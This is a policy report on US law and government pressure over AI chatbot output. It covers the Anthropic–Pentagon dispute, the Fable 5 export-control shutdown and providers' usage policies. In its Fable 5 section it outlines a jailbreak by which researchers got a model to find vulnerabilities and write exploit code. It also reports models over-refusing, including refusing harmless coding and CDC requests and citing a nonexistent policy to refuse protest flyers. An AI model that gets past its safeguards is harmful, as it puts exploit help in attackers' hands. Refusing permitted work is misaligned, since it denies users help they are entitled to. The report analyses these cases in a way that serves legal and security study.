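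*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known ruling on chatbots. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025, federal district judge Anne Conway in Florida let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, and no appeals court will review it because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

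Even if answers are protected, the government can punish defamation, fraud and incitement. Most other laws that single out particular content must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the narrowest means of serving it.

The federal government accuses states of dictating what models say. A December 2025 executive order directs officials to identify state laws that require models to alter truthful output, and to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, the president also complains of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* quotes that passage and predicts that states will contest the order. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the outcome depends on Congress and the courts.

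### The "Woke AI" order

President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on 23 July 2025. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles", but doesn't regulate chatbots for the public. The order's first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity".

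The second principle is ideological neutrality. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers. The order makes an exception for judgments that the user asks for or can readily see.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) says the administration aims to protect Americans from AI answers that sacrifice accuracy to ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. That was a real failure, and users who wanted an accurate picture had good reason to complain.

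The White House Office of Management and Budget turned the principles into purchasing rules in its memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Vendors have to measure political bias in their models and disclose it, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies (Mondaq, *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*). The memo is due to expire on 11 December 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence*.

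Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation makes it harder for officials to dictate particular answers, but it also makes a vendor's compliance poor evidence that its model is neutral. Vendors still face a real threat, because under the order an agency that ends a contract over a breach of the principles can charge the vendor for removing the model.

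It is hard to tell whether the order has changed models outside government. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in its models in autumn 2025, but the timing alone doesn't show that the order prompted the tests.

### Can a buyer insist on neutrality?

Courts are especially hostile to viewpoint discrimination, in which the government favours one side of a debate. Critics of the order argue that its neutrality rule does this. The order calls DEI a dogma and associates it with ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, but names no conservative counterpart.

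Suppose an agency asks two models why average incomes differ between racial groups. One lists discrimination among several causes and the other leaves it out. An official who follows the order's examples has more reason to object to the first model, even though the second model's answer is less complete. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court was sceptical of the government making this kind of correction, writing that "it is no job for government to decide what counts as the right balance" of private expression.

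The administration's defenders can reply that *Moody* concerned state laws controlling what private platforms showed the public, whereas here the government is a customer. An agency may specify the contents of a history pamphlet it commissions, and it is likewise speaking for itself when it answers citizens' letters with a chatbot. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family-planning projects on the condition that they not counsel patients about abortion.

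This reply is convincing for a model that the agency itself uses, but it doesn't justify using a contract to control what the vendor says elsewhere. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule reached beyond the funded programme. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) cited that case in a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The ruling suggests that, under the "Woke AI" order, an agency may demand a neutral assistant for its own staff but may not cancel the contract because the vendor's public chatbot criticised the president.

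How officials apply the order also matters. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a vague requirement to consider "decency" when awarding arts grants, but warned that using it to penalise disfavoured views would present a different case. A vendor that failed to overturn the order as written could therefore still win a challenge against an agency that applied it only to left-leaning answers.

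A harder problem arises when one model serves both the government and the public. A vendor that finds a separate government version too expensive may change the public model too, much as a company can end up applying a foreign government's demand worldwide. Courts might treat that change as the vendor's own commercial choice, even though the government's purchasing rule led to it.

### Complaints from officials

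In October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wrote to Google about Gemma, its family of open-weight models. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma had invented an allegation involving a state trooper and supplied links that did not lead to any such story. Blackburn called this defamation, alleged a pattern of bias against conservatives, and told Google to shut the model down until the company could control it.

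Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. Google said it had built Gemma for developers, but other people had been using it there to ask factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, and copies already downloaded kept working.

Blackburn had a strong complaint, since a false accusation of a crime can be defamatory. But Google responded by removing Gemma from the site, which also ended its harmless uses there. A filter on questions about crimes by named people would have been a narrower response.

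Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, had a weaker complaint because it concerned opinions, which nobody can prove false. In July 2025, he wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some chatbots had ranked Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Microsoft's chatbot had reportedly declined to rank them. Bailey suggested that the rankings might be deceptive business practices under state consumer law, and he demanded internal records about how the companies design their chatbots.

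Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee had made similar accusations against the Biden administration. *Censorship's Next Frontier*, which the committee's Republican majority published in December 2024, accused the administration of pressing AI companies to censor their models in the name of fighting misinformation and bias. The report relied heavily on public policies, such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, companies' voluntary commitments and federal research grants. These show what the administration wanted from the companies, but they are weak evidence that officials coerced anyone. The committee's reasoning also applies to the later "Woke AI" order, because telling companies to remove bias from their models means telling them to change the models' answers, whichever party is in power.

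### Persuasion or coercion

Officials may criticise a company and try to change its mind, but they may not threaten it to suppress speech. The Supreme Court explained the difference in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA, a gun-rights group, claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had privately told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook legal violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment.

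The test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct as a threat of government action to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

On these factors, Blackburn's letter looks more like persuasion. Her wording was blunt, but a single senator can't fine Google or withdraw its product. Bailey's letters look more like coercion, because an attorney general can investigate and sue, and he named the law he might use. In 2025, a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped Texas's attorney general from enforcing a comparable demand for records against Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, because he had probably issued it in retaliation for the group's reporting. But a legal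 test based on threats will miss some effective pressure. Google withdrew access after Blackburn's letter, while there is no public sign that any company changed its chatbot in response to Bailey's.

Users who suspect such pressure also have to prove that it affected them. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. The plaintiffs had to show that a particular platform would probably restrict one of them in the near future because of a particular official's pressure. They couldn't, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun doing so before some of the officials' contacts with them.

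A chatbot user would find this even harder. Social media users at least know which post disappeared, whereas a refused request may succeed on the next attempt. The chatbot user would have to show that an official made a demand, that the provider changed the model because of it, that the change caused the refusal, and that a court order would undo it. Only the provider and the officials are likely to have that evidence. The provider could sue more easily, but it may prefer to comply and stay on good terms with the government.

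### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic did sue, in a dispute where the government wanted fewer restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, later used Claude Gov, a version for national security. Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

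Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He offered to help the Department switch suppliers. The Department held that elected leaders and the military, not a vendor, should decide how to use lawful tools. Its spokesman denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

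Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree. If it refused, he would name it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

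In a memo supporting the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence for this. The Department tests each new model before deploying it, and Anthropic can't see, change or shut down the model once it is deployed. In court, the government relied instead on the risk that Anthropic might hide changes in a future model.

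| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
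| Free-speech claim | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

On retaliation, the California court found that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. Michael had complained in his memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same steps without the speech, and it failed. The judge noted that the Department had praised Claude for two years under the same restrictions. The day after the designation, Michael had also emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

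The government argued that courts should give it more leeway because it was acting as a customer. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), courts weigh a contractor's free speech against the government's interest in running its operations well. The California judge held that this balancing test didn't apply, because barring private companies from dealing with each other goes far beyond ending a contract. She added that Anthropic would win even if the test applied. She also accepted that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

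In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Department. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court found that the refused contract terms, not Anthropic's advocacy, had caused the company's exclusion. The Department had tolerated that advocacy for years and had kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI.

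The two rulings are partly compatible. The statutes differ, and the California case also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, which are harder to explain as a contract dispute. But the courts drew opposite conclusions about motive from the same events. Anthropic's refusal and its public criticism came at the same time, so the timing fits both retaliation for speech and a dispute over terms. Michael's complaint about the press strongly suggests that speech played some part, though the Department might well have dropped Claude over the refusal alone.

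Anthropic had unusually good evidence because officials attacked it in public. *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026) criticises both the flimsy security allegations and the hostile posts. A company would have a much weaker case if officials kept their reasons to themselves.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of the statute could affect other restrictions that companies train into their models. The two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. But the majority relied on the fact that Anthropic also trains Claude to decline some tasks, holding that such training can "manipulate" a product. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can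 Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Government users sometimes encounter trained refusals. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, wanted to limit "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the government could otherwise designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

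Neither court decided whether a model's answers, or the limits a provider trains into it, are protected speech. The California judge did not rule on Anthropic's viewpoint discrimination claim because the retaliation claim was enough.

For now, the Department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the Department, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government replied that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The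 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

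## What happened when the United States cut off access to Claude Fable 5?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned the government's own use of Claude. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

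The Department has not published the order. Its wording is known from journalists who saw copies and from lawyers' summaries, and much of the other information comes from Anthropic or unnamed officials.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against being used for this. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

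Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything harmful. It gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than any earlier model.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with his concerns, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

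Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day's events from unnamed sources on both sides. An official said the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

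The administration and Anthropic blame each other. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that it acted "reluctantly" after he refused, Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the launch. Officials have not confirmed that, and one told Axios that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

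Accounts also differ on whether Amodei was available. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official claims that Anthropic described him as unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denies there was a retreat and says executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

### The terms of the letter

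The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Amodei. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes from a copy seen by Bloomberg. Anthropic needed an individual licence "until further notice" to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying.

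American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". The letter therefore also covered foreigners living in the country, including those who worked at Anthropic.

Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain or use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report carried by iTnews. Bloomberg, working from its own copy of the letter, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be right if Lutnick named the risk but offered no facts to support it. Anthropic also says the letter gave no details of the security concern. It was Sacks, other officials and Anthropic who linked the restrictions to the jailbreak.

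Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

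The second ground is a regulation that lets the Department tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use. Lawyers call this notice an "is-informed" letter. The Department sends them fairly regularly to companies that export chips to China, usually about particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

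Mayer Brown sees two main legal difficulties. People who use Fable 5 through a website or a programming interface receive only its answers, not the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the Department power over remote access, which suggests that the Department did not already have it.

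The other difficulty is that the military-intelligence rule names particular countries, while the letter applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Chinese intelligence officer. But Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

On the day of the order, Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, which called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. The company objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for now, so finding one narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model.

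Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. It reports that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned that Fable 5 wrote such code.

These are Anthropic's own tests, but the company has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

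The government has published no evidence for its view. Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities, according to Fortune (2026), and one told Axios that no other company's model reached the level of Mythos. Anthropic's tests don't fully resolve this concern, because they cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained, not what a more persistent attacker might have obtained with the same method. If officials had evidence of something worse, they could have shown it to Anthropic in confidence. The company says it received only verbal evidence before the shutdown.

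### What users lost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The model had been out for three days, so this is presumably the number of people who could have used it. Those people could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and other companies' chatbots. For someone drafting a letter or checking homework, the loss was probably small.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to look for Fable 5 in their internal tools, customer services and automated agents, and to redirect those systems to another model or switch them off. Some businesses might have been using Fable 5 without choosing it, because their software automatically adopts the newest model.

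Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model "integral to building and operating its platform" (quoted in MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Unless Legion had early access, it had used the model for three days at most. The company may have exaggerated its dependence or reorganised its work around the model very quickly.

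Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems lost a tool that had no equal, if Anthropic's description of it is accurate. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown also reduced the cyber capabilities of American allies. The order was meant to protect against hackers, but it took a defensive tool away from some of their potential targets. The size of the damage is unknown because the public evidence consists mainly of such reports and Legion's complaint.

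### Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable until the Department lifted the controls on both models four days later.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, as conditions of that decision, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

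Anthropic also changed the safeguards, working with the government on a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When Fable 5 blocks a request, the user is notified and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic admits that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, the only source for this claim, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

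The order to cut off access therefore led to a restriction on what the model could say. No public document required this particular classifier, and Anthropic might have blocked the technique eventually, since it regularly updates its safeguards. But Sacks had said the government would lift the order once the company fixed the jailbreak. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, so without the order it had little reason to add a stricter filter within three weeks and annoy programmers.

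The government also gained influence over later releases. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for companies to show new models to the government before release. After the shutdown, Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. When the controls ended, Lutnick announced that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. No law required such approval. A person familiar with the events had already told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime".

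### Was it censorship?

The government said it was concerned that Fable 5 could help with cyberattacks, and there is no sign that it objected to any opinion the model expressed. An order made for that reason denies access to a model without suppressing a viewpoint, and users who wanted to criticise the president could still do so with Opus 4.8.

At the end of the dispute, Lutnick wrote of "alignment across the US Government" in a post that Republic World quotes. He probably meant that the agencies now agreed with each other. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which sounds more like a demand about what the model says.

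The evidence fits a security decision better than punishment for speech. The complaint came from Amazon and other companies, the Department lifted the controls within three weeks, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model. The government could still have had a hidden motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon's decision to name it a supply chain risk, and Just Security notes that some people suspected officials of singling the company out. Bad relations may have made officials less patient.

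People who call the shutdown censorship can reply that users lose the same lawful answers whatever the motive. The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992 and is bound by Article 19. Under that article, even a national-security restriction must rest on a clear law and use the least intrusive means.

The order meets neither condition well. The regulations were public, but nobody could have learned from them that answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. According to Axios, Anthropic was already blocking America's adversaries on its own, yet the order covered all foreigners. A new classifier eventually satisfied the government, so a narrower remedy existed.

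Officials can answer that, if Sacks's account is accurate, they first asked for a narrower remedy, and that leaving Fable 5 online while Anthropic built that remedy would have left the risk in place. They can also point out, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* does, that the order didn't require a shutdown for Americans. This last point is weak because the order took effect at once and left Anthropic no time to build a nationality check, so a general shutdown was the predictable result.

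On the public evidence, the shutdown was a badly justified and probably disproportionate security measure, not government-directed censorship. The new filter is harder to classify, because it resulted from government pressure and also blocks some lawful help with code. But blocking harmless requests seems to have been a side effect, so "overbroad content restriction" describes the filter better than "censorship" does.

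### Four other cases

The same questions give different answers for other models that governments or companies have withheld.

| Decision | Was a viewpoint the target? | Which lawful uses stopped? | What warning or reasons did people get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable 5, June 2026 | No sign of it | All uses of the model, worldwide | Hours for Anthropic, none for users; order unpublished |
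| China's blocking of ChatGPT, from February 2023 | Largely, yes | All uses, in mainland China | Regulators reportedly instructed companies in private |
| Indonesia's and Malaysia's blocks of Grok, January 2026 | No | All uses of Grok, in each country | Both governments gave public reasons; Malaysia first sent notices to X and xAI |
| OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, June 2026 | No sign of it | Public use, until a later launch | OpenAI disclosed the request |
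| OpenAI's limit on GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No | Advanced cyber work, for most users | OpenAI announced the limit before release |

China's block on ChatGPT is the clearest case of censorship. Chinese regulators reportedly told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer it to the public because its answers were uncensored. OpenAI also didn't offer its service in China, so the block wasn't the only obstacle for Chinese users.

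Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over its sexualised images of real people. The blocks also stopped people from using Grok to translate or look things up. Both countries restored access within weeks, after X added safeguards. As with Fable 5, governments cut off the whole product until the company restricted part of it. The main difference is that Indonesia and Malaysia publicly explained their decisions from the start.

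The American government could delay a model without issuing an order, as happened with GPT-5.6. OpenAI first released it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal", according to Sobhan. The model had not yet launched publicly, so nobody lost a tool they already relied on.

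OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced cyber functions for selected testers and offered the rest of the model more widely, which is the narrowest measure in the table. Anthropic had taken much the same approach, giving Mythos 5 to trusted organisations and Fable 5 to the public. The government intervened because it believed that the barrier between the two had failed, so a limit on one function will satisfy officials only if they trust the safeguards that enforce it.

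### Protections for people who lose access

No court ruled on the Fable 5 order. Legion dropped its suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the company's lawyers at Spencer Fane. A short emergency order can therefore end before a judge decides whether it was lawful. A challenge is also harder because Congress exempted most agency decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual law on public comment and court review.

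Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence the Department had and whether it had tested other models by the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and who could restore access, by what criteria and how soon. They asked whether any general version of the control would go through the public rulemaking that the Act requires.

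Other proposals would settle the standards in advance. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. It has also begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could produce the same results. The companies drafting the scale sell AI models, so the government would need to be able to check the scores itself.

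Mayer Brown suggests that the Department could publish the technical level at which a model becomes a concern, so that developers would know whether their models reach it. Just Security calls for public guidance on the threat and on what a company must do to end the restriction.

None of these proposals would make an emergency order expire by a set date or guarantee a quick hearing before a judge. American free-speech law offers a model for both. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a licensing board must act within a short fixed period, go to court if it wants to ban a film, and prove its case there. In 1999, a federal appeals panel applied those requirements to export licences for encryption software and found the licensing system unconstitutional. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export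 rules before the court could rule again.

The government could reply that it restricted Fable 5 because of what the model can do, not what it says. The Supreme Court requires fewer safeguards when a permit system ignores content, as it held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). Congress could still adopt the same safeguards by statute. An emergency order might lapse after, say, 14 days unless the Department gave the company its evidence and persuaded a judge, who could examine secret material in private. Officials could then act within hours against a real danger, but they could not leave a model switched off "until further notice" on an unexplained claim.

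By December 2026, no second order of this kind against a model had become public, although is-informed letters are private by default. The main change in the rules concerns chips. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

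The rule doesn't cover ordinary use of a chatbot. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that the Department appears to be claiming wider authority over remote access than before. The Department has not published a comparable rule on whether giving foreigners access to a model counts as an export.

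## What do companies restrict on their own, and who checks them?

Providers also restrict their models without a government order. They decide which requests are too dangerous, too offensive or too risky for their reputation, and they can change these decisions quickly. Some publish their rules, but outsiders have few ways to find out how the companies apply them.

### From a written rule to a refusal

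A usage policy tells customers what they may not do with a model, while a behaviour specification describes how the model itself should respond. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), a behaviour specification, ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Rules that OpenAI can vary through its own system messages come next, followed by instructions from developers who build on the model, the user's requests, and finally default guidelines. A user can get the model to mock him by asking, but no user or developer can authorise it to give the steps for making a biological weapon. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the Spec's goals.

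Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The public can comment but has no vote. OpenAI then trains its models to follow the Spec, which usually describes behaviour the company expects them to reach within about three months. It admits that its released models don't fully follow the Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation and sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour. A published rule is therefore good evidence of what a company wants but weaker evidence of how its model behaves.

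Anthropic rewards Claude during training for answers that reflect chosen values, including equal treatment of political views, and also includes an instruction to be neutral in Claude.ai's system prompt. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) adds that the company uses classifiers to look for violations and has a separate team that investigates organised abuse. Customers who break the rules can lose access. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules (OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025)).

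### The rules of three providers

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Google has a Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy (this report cites the December 2024 version) and separate guidelines for the Gemini app.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
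| Political persuasion | Bans political campaigning, lobbying and messages designed to manipulate a particular person or group | Permits campaign content but bans deception, such as fake statements by candidates or false voting information | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes that aim to deceive |
| Criticism of leaders | No ban, but no harassment or defamation | No ban, but no false claims about candidates and no humiliating of individuals | No ban, but no harassment |
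| Biological weapons | No detailed steps, whatever the reason for asking; general facts are fine | No help with designing, making or modifying agents; vetted life scientists can apply for looser safeguards | No guides to building weapons |
| Hacking | Bans malicious or abusive activity | Bans attacks without the system owner's permission; vetted defenders can apply for looser safeguards | Bans malware and phishing |

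The companies agree most about weapons and least about politics. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. OpenAI's models may still write one persuasive speech for a candidate. Anthropic used to prohibit all lobbying and campaigning, but relaxed that rule in 2025 because it also blocked legitimate political writing and research.

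None of the three bans criticism of leaders, so these rules don't explain why Claude and Gemini refused to write protest flyers about Xi Jinping in the Oversight Board's experiment. Some models cited a policy against criticising any world leader, but as far as the Oversight Board could tell, no such policy existed. Anthropic's ban on humiliating people makes no exception for politicians, but a model that applied it evenly would also have refused the flyers about Donald Trump.

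Companies can give governments different terms than they give the public. OpenAI grants exceptions to approved partners case by case, and Anthropic can adapt its restrictions for government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Anthropic also forbids customers from using Claude to identify content for a government to censor, a rare example of a provider's rule that protects other people's speech from the state.

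### When a company's choice changed political answers

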